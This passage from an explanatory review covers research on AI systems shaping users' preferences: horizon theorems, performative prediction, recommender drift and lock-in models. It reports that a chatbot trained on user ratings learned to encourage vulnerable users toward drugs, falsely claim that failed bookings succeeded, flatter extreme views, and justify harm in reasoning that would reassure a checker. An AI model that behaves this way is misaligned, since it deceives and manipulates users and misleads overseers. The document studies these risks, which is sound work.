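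$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) > \varepsilon$$

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state, *s*′ is the state just after the influence, π<sub>0</sub> stands for any policy that never influences the person, and ε is a positive number. In all such cases, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. In plain words, if the changed person would on average give even slightly higher ratings than the unchanged person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will change them.

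The reason is that changing someone lowers the system's reward once but raises the ratings it gets at every later step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but the same arithmetic applies. Converting him loses 200 points at the start and gains 90 points a step over leaving him alone, so the gain exceeds the loss after 200/90, or about 2.2, steps. The condition doesn't depend on whether the person would approve of the change. However, the theorem doesn't give the number of steps needed, and if developers give distant rewards less weight, as they often do, a small gain per step may never make up for a large initial loss.

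Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some kinds of influence on people's preferences. A system that plans only three steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten, and its objective doesn't reward accepting a worse result now for a better one after the third step. But the objective also leaves out any harm that the system's influence causes after that step.

Clickbait is the standard example. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site gives an ordinary article 5 points and a clickbait headline 8, but after clicking on one stops trusting the site and gives everything on it 2. A system that maximizes points over a single step chooses clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait brings 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 points, while showing only ordinary articles brings 50. A longer horizon therefore protects the reader until the last step. If the system plans for exactly ten steps, it will show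 clickbait at the tenth, because losing the reader's trust can no longer reduce its total. The optimal policy in Carroll and colleagues' version of the example also ends with clickbait.

Changing a recommender's horizon may remove one kind of influence on people and introduce another. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender optimized over months could also learn that habit-forming content keeps people watching, an effect that a system optimized only for the next click could not plan for.

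Neither a shorter nor a longer horizon is always safer. In another of the paper's examples, influencing the person loses 10 points a step for two steps and then earns 9 points, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone earns a steady 1 point a step. Influence scores higher only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one. Real systems are unlikely to behave so strangely, but developers rarely know at which horizons influence starts or stops being optimal in their own systems.

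### Retraining on people who have already changed

Another idea is to retrain the system often, since fresh data should keep it close to people's values as they drift. This works when something other than the system causes the drift, as when a new illness changes how people feel about crowded trains, but much less well when the system causes it.

This problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast an economy, because people would react to any forecast they took seriously. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that if people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after publication.

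*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea into machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When predictions change the data in this way, developers usually retrain the model on the latest data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce results in the same model.

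A constructed example shows what stability can conceal. Suppose people's enthusiasm for gambling runs from 0 to 1, and a popular assistant has a stance *m* on the same scale. After a few months of using the assistant, people's average view is

$$0.2 + 0.8m$$

People start with a stance of 0.2, and the developers give the assistant the same stance. After each round, the developers measure people's views again and retrain the assistant to match.

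| Round | Assistant's stance | People's view afterwards | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.590 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.672 | 0.082 |
| In the end | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The developers see the gap between the assistant and its users shrink by a fifth each round until it vanishes, so by their measure alignment steadily improves until it is perfect. Over the same rounds, the users go from mild interest in gambling to complete enthusiasm for it. No round of training rewards the assistant for changing users' preferences, and retraining more often would only change them sooner.

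The outcome depends heavily on how strongly the assistant influences people. If the 0.8 were 0.1, views would settle at 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which is a negligible change. The chatbot that covertly argued about basic income had only a tiny effect, which suggests that weak influence is more realistic for many topics today. Strong influence is more plausible if most of what people read on a subject comes from the same system.

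Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if people react weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes those conditions. When people react strongly, there may be no single stable model, or none that a computer could find in reasonable time, but a stable mixture of several models can exist. These results do not establish whether people would have wanted the outcome that retraining settles on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model collects never give a reason to change it.

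They also distinguish two ways for a model to predict people well. It can learn what people are like, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. If φ is the model now in use and *m* is its possible replacement, the new model's error is

$$\text{Risk}(m, D(\varphi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(m, D(m)) - \text{Risk}(m, D(\varphi))\big]$$

*D*(φ) is how people behave under the current model, and *D*(*m*) is how they would behave under the new one. Learning lowers the first term, while steering lowers the part in brackets, which ordinary machine learning assumes to be zero.

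An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows that a model can lower its average error by steering people, even when the rates it predicts are wrong. Suppose one kind of viewer clicks on a video 60 per cent of the time when the model predicts 50 per cent. Each point added to the prediction makes the model promote the video harder, which raises the true rate by 0.3 points. A second kind of viewer clicks 40 per cent of the time at the same prediction, and each point taken off the prediction lowers their rate by 0.3 points. Retraining settles at a prediction of 64.3 per cent for the first kind, which matches their click rate once they have reacted. Yet a model that predicts 75 per cent has a lower average squared error, 0.225 compared with 0.230, even though the true rate is only 67.5 per cent. The exaggerated prediction adds some error, but it removes more by pushing each kind of viewer's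 click rate further from 50 per cent, which makes their clicks easier to predict.

Plain retraining would not find that exaggerated model, because it fits each new model to the latest observed behaviour. A company that tested several models on real people and kept the one with the lowest error could find the exaggerated model without knowing why its error was lowest.

### How selection reveals a hidden incentive

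Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested that possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They distinguished between whether an incentive exists and whether a learning system responds to it. A recommender scored on accuracy can always improve its score by making its users more predictable. But if it is trained to optimize only the current prediction, the incentive may stay hidden, and the recommender behaves as though it were absent. They examined whether a seemingly harmless change to the training method could make the system respond to the incentive.

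One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point on the next turn. The researchers trained the learner to maximize only its score on the current turn, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added population-based training, a common method for tuning AI systems that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners then often cooperated. Those that happened to cooperate scored higher on the next turn, so the selection step copied them, although none had learned to take future points into account.

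Krueger and colleagues then built a toy simulation of a news recommender, in which showing users a topic increases their interest in it and users who dislike what they see come back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. At the same level of accuracy, recommenders given population-based training changed their users more than those trained without it, but only above about 60 per cent accuracy. Less accurate recommenders did not pick up the incentive to change users, which suggests that this kind of influence could appear as systems improve.

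As a remedy, the researchers tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the results of its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender. One of the algorithms also failed a simple test with no selection step, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. The drift in the recommender was partly built in, since the researchers wrote the rule that exposure increases interest. The experiment still showed that the choice of training method changed how much drift occurred while the stated goal stayed the same.

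### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Language models allow a more realistic test, because they can flatter, leave out information and lie. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had it talk with users simulated by other language models, collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its answers, and trained it on those ratings. They repeated this cycle until the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising.

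Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully in four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told it, as their therapist, that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to a drug, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. It learned to encourage them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. It learned to say that the booking had gone through. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and it learned to leave out the risks. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions, and it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, became harmful in the same way.

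Harmful behaviour may be unsurprising when every simulated user rewards it, so in the therapy conversations the researchers made most users give sensible ratings. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else responsible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language then showed no difference from the original model, because they don't include simulated users like the vulnerable 2 per cent.

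The remedies worked only in part. Adding conventional safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking case, however, this filtering led the chatbot to stop lying about the booking and use a subtler trick, talking users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

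When asked to write out its reasoning before answering, the chatbot nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Someone checking that reasoning for signs of bad intent could easily be reassured. The justifications don't show that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues concede that the ratings in the third kind of conversation were unrealistic, since users who did the harmful thing always enjoyed it and felt better about the chatbot. The simulated users also followed fixed rating rules, so the experiment shows a chatbot learning to exploit people's preferences more than to change them. The researchers point to a study from about the same time by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human judgements made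 models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Paid evaluators should be harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about them.

A public example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered people too much. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update included other changes too, so the episode is consistent with the simulations but doesn't establish that the ratings caused the flattery.

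*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training a model towards high reward scores makes it agree more with users' mistakes if agreeing answers are more common among the original model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers overall. For example, if a model accepts a user's false assumption in 30 per cent of all its answers, but in 60 per cent of those the reward model scores highest, training will raise the overall rate above 30 per cent. The researchers measured this difference across several models and sets of questions, and found that it predicted whether agreement rose or fell after training.

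The condition could also explain a more reassuring finding. Sharma and colleagues found that picking answers with a reward model barely changed how often Claude took over users' judgements, which is what would happen if the reward model didn't favour such answers. Training on approval is therefore dangerous to the extent that approval favours the wrong answers, and developers can measure that before they train.

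Making models more capable does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flaws in their training signals, argues that some larger models flatter users more because they are better at working out what a user already believes, and so at repeating it. Williams and colleagues' small chatbot needed the same skill to pick out its vulnerable users.

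### Influence without a plan

The strongest reason to doubt that any of this affects people's values is that current systems do not plan over their users' lives. Standard preference training rewards a chatbot for its next answer, not for whether Alice has become easier to please months later. Theorem 1 requires a long horizon, so it would seem not to apply. Williams and colleagues' results support this doubt somewhat. They found no significant increase in harm when training over as many as ten steps rather than one or two, though they attributed this to unstable training.

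Selection can favour systems that influence people even when those systems don't plan to. In one experiment, the harmful behaviour appeared in conversations of one or two turns. Krueger and colleagues' learners ignored future results, but the selection step still favoured those whose earlier moves had improved those results. In the gambling example, a system that only tried to match its users moved them from 0.2 to the top of the scale.

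Repeated retraining can make a system that optimizes one choice at a time act as if it were planning ahead. In 2016 YouTube described a recommender that chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching, including time spent on videos it would recommend later. Suppose a video slightly increases people's appetite for a long series. The first version of the recommender learns that people who see the video stay a little longer, and recommends it more. The next version learns from people who saw the video and then received better-chosen episodes, so it predicts even longer viewing. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, these rounds converge on the policy that a system planning over the whole session would have chosen. They add that predictions are often poor in practice, that audiences change for other reasons, and that platforms also filter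 and reorder the recommendations.

But selection can only favour influence that affects something the company measures. If a chatbot made Alice care less about her health over five years, and this never affected a rating, a renewal or a choice between two versions of the chatbot, selection would not favour that change, though it could still happen as a side effect. The reply is therefore strong when applied to influence within a conversation or a viewing session, but weaker when applied to slow changes in what people value.

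How much weaker depends on what companies measure. Carroll and colleagues cite a very large short-video platform whose engineers used reinforcement learning to train its recommender to bring users back. That training already rewards effects that outlast a session. A chatbot company might train only on single answers but still decide which version to release by how many users renew their subscriptions. To avoid rewarding long-term effects on users, it would also have to stop choosing versions by renewals.

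## Objectives fixed to present-day preferences

An assistant judged by Alice's wishes as they change can improve its score by changing them. One remedy is to record what she wants at the start and judge everything the assistant does by that record, even if her wishes change later. If the assistant then soothes her into enjoying fast food, her enjoyment doesn't improve its score, because her recorded preferences are still against eating it.

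Carroll and colleagues call this objective initial reward. Over *H* steps, the system maximises the expected value of

$$R_{\theta_0}(\text{step } 1) + R_{\theta_0}(\text{step } 2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(\text{step } H)$$

where θ<sub>0</sub> is the person's evaluative state when the developers recorded it. That one state scores every step, including steps that take place years later, when the person may judge them quite differently.

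This works as intended for ordinary Bob. His converted self's scores of 100 never enter the sum, so converting him isn't worthwhile at any horizon. A company would be using something like initial reward if it learned a personal reward model for each customer and then trained an assistant to maximise that model's scores over long simulated conversations.

### Keeping people as they were

The outcome depends heavily on Bob's preferences at the time they are recorded. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 at every step, so the system never stops. If he happened to lose interest, the system would convert him back, because he would have approved of this when his preferences were recorded. Retraining on new data might not help either, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will still ask for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues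 expect a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that relies on a fixed record of its user's preferences. If the user endorsed an unhealthy pattern of thought at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging it, even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

A fixed objective can even reward a system for getting in someone's way. In a cooking game that the researchers describe, a robot helps a player who likes carrying plates and has no interest in onions. Doing a task makes the player like it more, so a player who picks up an onion just to raise the team's score might begin to like working with onions. A robot that counts only the player's original tastes has a reason to block the player from reaching the onions.

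The same problem can arise less dramatically, without the AI blocking anything. Suppose a couple ask an assistant to find them a house with a garden, near a station. An estate agent might persuade them to see a bright top-floor flat that meets neither condition, and they might love it. An assistant that filters by the original list never shows them the flat, so they never find out that they cared more about light than about gardens. They lose a chance to develop their values, even though nobody has pushed those values in any direction.

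### Changing people to satisfy their old wishes

Under initial reward, a system gets no credit for making people easier to please, but it can still get credit for actions that change them along the way. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Derek, a character they adapt from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if he did become a poet, he would hate it.

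Derek rated the life of a poet highly when his preferences were recorded, so the best policy is to push him into it and keep encouraging him. The objective therefore creates an influence incentive, since this policy changes his evaluative state and moves him away from the preferences the objective protects. As a poet, he rates each step at −10, but the system's score doesn't fall, because it depends on his recorded preferences.

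In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration. If it persuades him to aim for three units, he drinks two, which fully satisfies his original preferences. But under his new preferences, he falls short every day, worries about it, and rates those two units at −5.

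The reader of the news site from the clickbait example would also fare badly. A system fixed to the preferences she had when she trusted the site scores clickbait at 8 points every time, though she gives it only 2 once she has lost that trust. Over ten steps the system records 80 points, while she gives 26, and the system never detects the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that the gap between the two totals can be arbitrarily large.

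Derek's assistant may not have done wrong. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and people help friends who make similar choices, such as going to medical school or on a polar expedition. That defence is harder to make for Charlie or the reader, who never agreed to any trade. Even for Derek, it better justifies helping him start than urging him on after ten miserable years. Under one variant of the objective, an assistant consults the user's current preferences at every step and plans as though they will last. It would stop encouraging Derek once he was unhappy, but it would still push him into poetry to begin with and keep Bob from changing back after his conversion.

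### An assistant that is unsure what people want

Many researchers would object that no sensible assistant treats its first record of Alice as certain. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed what is now called an assistance game. A person and a robot share a score determined by the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a range of guesses about those preferences and revises them by watching what the person does. Because its guesses may be wrong, it has reason to ask questions and accept correction.

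This is a real improvement when the developers have recorded Alice's wishes badly. It doesn't help when her wishes change, because in the standard game the unknown preferences stay the same from beginning to end. Suppose the assistant at first thinks it equally likely that she cares most about health or most about comfort. Each healthy order is four times as likely if she puts health first, and each unhealthy order is four times as likely if she puts comfort first. After 30 healthy orders, the odds that she puts health first are

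$$4^{30} \approx 10^{18}$$

to one. If her values then change for good, the assistant needs 30 unhealthy orders just to get back to even odds. After a year of healthy orders it would need another year. The doubt that once made it cautious has gone by the time it is needed.

The assumption also prevents the assistant from recognizing its own part in the change. If it has soothed Alice into eating burgers, it can interpret her eating them only as evidence of what she wanted all along, because no action in the game can change her preferences.

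Developers could instead model preferences as changing over time. The assistant could then detect that Alice had changed, but developers would still have to tell it which version of Alice to serve. More information about her would not settle that choice. Carroll and colleagues assume the AI has complete information about every evaluative state a person could reach and what leads from one to another, yet the conflicts between those states remain.

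### Assistants that lag behind their users

The harm from an outdated objective should grow as the world changes around it. Tomašev and colleagues, three researchers at Google DeepMind, try to work out by how much. The core of their model is the pull of an assistant towards its picture of the user's past. In the full model, the user also learns from experience, and conditions keep changing:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha\,(M - V) + w\,(E - V)$$

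$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda\,(V - M)$$

$$E = vt$$

*V* is the user's values, *M* is the assistant's model of them, and *E*, the environment, is the set of values that would serve the user best in current conditions. The assistant influences the user's values with strength α, and the user learns from the environment at rate *w*. The assistant updates its model at rate λ, and conditions change at speed *v*. The researchers' simulations have 1,000 users and 60 dimensions of value, and they add the influence of friends and some random exploration.

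After a while, all three move at the same speed, one behind the other. The assistant's model moves at λ times its distance from the user, so to keep up at speed *v* it must trail by *v*/λ. That gap pulls the user back with a force of α*v*/λ. The user must therefore trail the environment by enough for learning to overcome the pull and still produce movement at speed *v*:

$$w\,(E - V) = v + \frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E - V = \frac{(\alpha + \lambda)\,v}{\lambda w}$$

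With the paper's default settings (λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002), the gaps are:

| Assistant's pull, α | Assistant behind user | User behind environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

These assistants do update, but slowly. A fixed objective corresponds to λ = 0, and the user's gap then grows without limit as long as the assistant has any pull. At α = 0.1, the user's values move a third as fast as the environment and are 0.67 behind after 500 steps. If conditions changed once and then held steady, the user would move a third of the way to the new values and stay there.

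An assistant that updates slowly causes a delay instead. Tomašev and colleagues simulated one extreme shock and found that a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 was still badly adapted when the run ended 120 steps later. By the equations above, roughly 37 per cent of the initial gap would remain at that point, compared with 6 per cent for α = 0.1. They also prove that the effects of a single shock eventually die away if the assistant updates at all. So their term "lock-in" mostly describes very slow change, which can still be serious if a step is a year.

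### The trust trap

Users in the model cannot easily tell that they have fallen behind the environment. Their chance of relying on the assistant depends on how closely its picture of them matches their values, and the gap between the two is always 0.02 in the table. With the default settings, they rely on it 99.8 per cent of the time, whether they are 0.04 or 0.24 behind the environment. The assistant seems to understand them perfectly, partly because it has kept them close to its picture of them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding any gap, so users keep trusting an assistant whose picture of them is badly out of date.

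The trap would also defeat an obvious safety check, which is to survey users about how well the assistant reflects their values. A developer who ran this survey would get excellent results in every row of the table.

### What the model assumes

The paper calls α "alignment strength", and one of its theorems states that users do worse as α rises. But α measures how strongly the assistant influences the user, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge in a note on the term, so the theorem is not an argument against alignment. An assistant could carry out Alice's instructions faithfully and barely influence her, while a badly aligned one could influence her a great deal. The theorem concerns influence towards a person's past, and it follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The model assumes that *E* is the best position for a user's values, so anything that holds users away from it must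 harm them.

Changing conditions can reward worse values. If a government starts rewarding people for informing on their neighbours, it is good to adapt slowly. The researchers concede this and say a strong pull towards older values might protect people against, for example, the erosion of human rights.

The assistant in the model also does nothing to help its user learn. A real one might explain how a new job market works or introduce the user to people who have already coped with it, which would raise *w*. At α = 0.1, doubling *w* halves the lag to 0.04, the same as with no pull from the assistant. But an assistant could also hinder adaptation. In an extension of the model, users see the world partly through the assistant's picture of them. If half of what they learn comes through that picture, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18. Whether assistants help or hinder adaptation is therefore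 an empirical question, but the basic model assumes an answer.

It has another odd feature, which exaggerates the danger of a fixed objective. Reliance on an assistant affects how well users do but not how much it influences them, so it still influences users who have stopped relying on it. Real people would probably abandon an assistant that had not updated its picture of them for years.

The basic model assumes that AI has no effect on conditions. If AI speeds up change by eliminating jobs or creating new options, *v* rises and every lag rises with it. In an extension where institutions adapt to what people currently value, AI that holds people back also holds back their institutions, an effect called double stagnation. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from experience, society changes at half the speed of the outside pressures when α = 0, a third when α = 0.1 and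 a seventh when α = 0.5. The gap between people and their institutions grows only from 0.02 to 0.034 because both have slowed down, so measuring that gap alone would wrongly suggest that society had adapted well.

Developers can also fix one set of values for all users by writing principles into a model that millions of people consult. In another extension, the influence of such principles never fades. For example, the circumstances of two communities might favour opposite values, +1 and −1, while the principles are neutral, at 0. If the principles influence the communities as strongly as experience does, their values settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet, and so suit each community's circumstances less well.

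### Evidence that AI narrows what people think about

A population can also get stuck in its current views because AI keeps learning from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes users who treat an AI's view as independent evidence, although the AI formed that view partly by learning from them. A user who tells the AI something and later hears it back counts the same evidence twice, then passes the extra confidence on.

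In their mathematical model, *n* users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each user's view a weight *a*, and each user gives the AI's view a weight *h*, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. A bit of unearned confidence that all the users share grows by a factor of *na* on its way into the AI and by *h* on its way back. If

$$n\,a\,h > 1$$

it grows with every round. Users keep collecting evidence of their own, but it can't catch up, and they become certain of something false. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. A million users would need far smaller weights, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger.

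In this model, an AI that never learned from its users would be safer, because the loop disappears when *a* = 0. The DeepMind model supports fast updating, because its danger is an outdated picture of the user. The two models lead to conflicting advice because each leaves out the other's danger. Developers who constantly updated their systems could avoid holding users back but still have those systems repeat users' own opinions to them.

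Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics were four real arguments from a Reddit forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one case, the group's average moved from near 0.5, an even split, to around 0.9. But the simulated people had been told to trust the authority and had no other source of information, so the convergence is unsurprising.

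The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts from users' messages and focused on the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They arranged the concepts in a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. If people and AI are reinforcing each other's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a version trained on more recent human data replaces an older one.

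Diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. The evidence for the second prediction was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data, although the other measures gave no clear result for one of them. The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check whether the result simply reflected a change in who was using the site. Among these users, diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

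Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its training data. For example, if it refused more political questions, users would soon stop asking them, and the messages would become less varied without anyone changing their mind. The study also measured what people wrote to a chatbot about, which is only an indirect measure of what they value. It is weak evidence that AI has locked in anybody's values, but it is a reason to run a proper experiment, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, as the researchers suggest.

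### Fixing only the deepest values

A defender of fixed objectives can reply that people's deepest values barely change. Alice, for example, has always cared about health, pleasure and the people she loves, and only her beliefs about how to act on those values change. On this view, developers should hold the deep values fixed and let the assistant keep learning the facts. The persuasion experiments lend this some support, since much of the change they measured could have been in people's beliefs, and most of the change faded within months.

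But people can keep all their values and still change what they want, by weighing those values differently. Suppose a salad scores 9 for health and 3 for pleasure, and a burger scores 2 and 10. If Alice gives health a weight of 0.6 and pleasure 0.4, the salad wins by 6.6 to 5.2. If she swaps the weights the next day, the burger wins by 6.8 to 5.4. A list of her deep values would be the same on both days, so her assistant couldn't use it to decide what to order. If developers fix the weights as well, they are again fixing something that changes.

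They would also have to separate values from beliefs, which current methods of learning preferences cannot do reliably. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to treat every change of belief as a change in what someone wants. They suggest that an objective could rate each step as the person would if they had correct beliefs, so that a system gains nothing by misleading them. That would deal with an assistant that told Alice fast food was harmless, but it is less clear how to treat her growing conviction that life is too short to count calories.

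### Including wishes about change

A better defence is that a fixed objective can still let people's preferences change. Alice could have told her assistant to follow her new wishes if she changed her mind after talking to her doctor, and to ignore them if the assistant had persuaded her to change it. This instruction, which expresses what philosophers call a meta-preference, would stay the same while her preferences changed in ways she had approved. Carroll and colleagues' framework can express meta-preferences only indirectly, but they suggest extending it so that people can rate a move from one evaluative state to another. This is mathematically possible because a fixed objective can take a person's whole history into account.

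This defence answers the complaint that fixed objectives must stop people from changing, but it is weak because it relies on whatever wishes about change people have today. Converted Bob may well want protection from anyone who would talk him out of his theories, and an assistant that honoured this wish would leave him even less able to change his mind. Derek's case is no easier, since he already wants to be a poet whether or not it makes him happy.

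People also can't give instructions about changes they can't imagine. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people care about in ways they could not have understood beforehand. Someone without children can tell an assistant to respect whatever they come to value as a parent, but that instruction would cover any change in their values, including changes the assistant caused. To be more precise, they would need to know which kinds of influence to accept.

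### Values that should stay locked

Some values arguably ought to be locked in. The 1984 United Nations Convention against Torture accepts no exceptional circumstances as a justification for torture, and few people would want an AI to relax that rule because opinion had shifted during a war. In the DeepMind model, a fixed assistant at α = 0.5 would limit such shifts, so users whose circumstances began to reward cruelty would move only an eleventh of the way towards it. The assistant would limit a shift towards kindness just as much.

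When the values are recorded matters here as much as it did for Bob. In 1700, courts in much of continental Europe used torture to obtain confessions, so an objective fixed to the prevailing values of the time could have protected torture instead of the ban. People today are probably right about torture, but they don't know which of their other values are wrong.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by restricting what an AI does and leaving people's opinions alone. An AI can refuse to help with torture without recording anyone's values or pulling anyone back towards them. Its users could still come to believe that torture is sometimes justified, and others could still argue them out of it.

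## Objectives that ask what people would have wanted without the AI

A fixed objective doesn't update if Alice changes her mind for her own reasons, and a tracking objective rewards her AI assistant for changing her mind. Some researchers have tried to avoid both problems by separating the changes an AI causes from those that would have happened anyway. They estimate how a person would have developed if the system had done nothing (the no-AI baseline), then either judge the system against that baseline or use it to remove the system's incentive to change people.

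### Scoring by the values people would have had

Carroll and colleagues call the simplest version natural-shifts reward. The system scores each step by every evaluative state θ that the person might have been in by then without it, weighted by how probable each state would have been:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Suppose that, without her assistant, there would be a 30 per cent chance that Alice no longer cared about her health by next year. She would give a burger −10 points if she still cared and 10 if she didn't. The assistant then scores a burger next year at 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4. It can't raise that score by soothing her, because the 30 per cent is the chance in a history where the assistant never spoke to her.

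This helps in a case where a fixed objective fails. Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, but he would recover after one step if left alone, so the system scores the first step using converted Bob's preferences and the other nine using ordinary Bob's. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns 100 − 900 = −800 points, while stopping after the first step earns 100 + 90 = 190.

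But the result depends on when the baseline starts. Suppose the system makes a new plan at every step, based on how Bob would develop if it left him alone from then on. It always scores the immediate step by the values of converted Bob, so it keeps showing him one more conspiracy theory and he never recovers. Developers can prevent this by keeping the original starting point, but every year they have to speculate more about who Bob would have become.

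Natural-shifts reward is no better than a fixed objective for people who would not have changed on their own. Without his assistant, Derek would have kept dreaming of being a poet, so the assistant still pushes him into a life he hates. The reader of the news site would have kept trusting it, so the system keeps scoring clickbait as if the reader still trusted the site, even though the system has already destroyed that trust.

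### Forbidding influence altogether

A stricter version, which Carroll and colleagues call constrained real-time reward, lets the system satisfy people's preferences at each moment, but only through policies that don't influence those preferences. Each way a person's evaluative state could develop must be as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. Under this objective, the system leaves Bob and Derek alone and gives the reader ordinary news.

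Evaluative states include beliefs and moods, so the condition, read literally, could forbid an assistant even from telling Alice that her train is late, since this changes what she believes and perhaps how she feels. Carroll and colleagues warn that the condition may permit little beyond inaction. It can also forbid the system from protecting people. If another website is about to draw Bob into conspiracy theories, his conversion is part of the baseline, so the system is not allowed to prevent it.

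### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues' third proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence that nobody the person could become would object to. Let EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) be the total that a policy is expected to earn if evaluative state θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

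The system must then choose a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one evaluative state and at least as good for all the others. This never requires comparing one self's points with another's. For Bob, the totals over three steps are:

| What the system does | Ordinary Bob's total | Converted Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −300 |
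| Shows conspiracy theories once | −80 | −100 |
| Shows them every time | −300 | 300 |

Each time the system shows a conspiracy theory, ordinary Bob's total falls by 110 points, so he vetoes any policy that ever shows one. That leaves only inaction. Converted Bob gives inaction the lowest possible total, but he can't veto it, because the rule compares every policy with inaction itself. The rule therefore favours the status quo rather than a compromise between the two Bobs.

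Selves who would exist only if the AI misbehaved also get a veto. Suppose the system could warn Bob about conspiracy theories. A version of Bob who believed them would probably object, and his objection would block the warning even if only the system's own manipulation could ever make Bob believe them. The more ways a system has of changing people, the more such selves there are.

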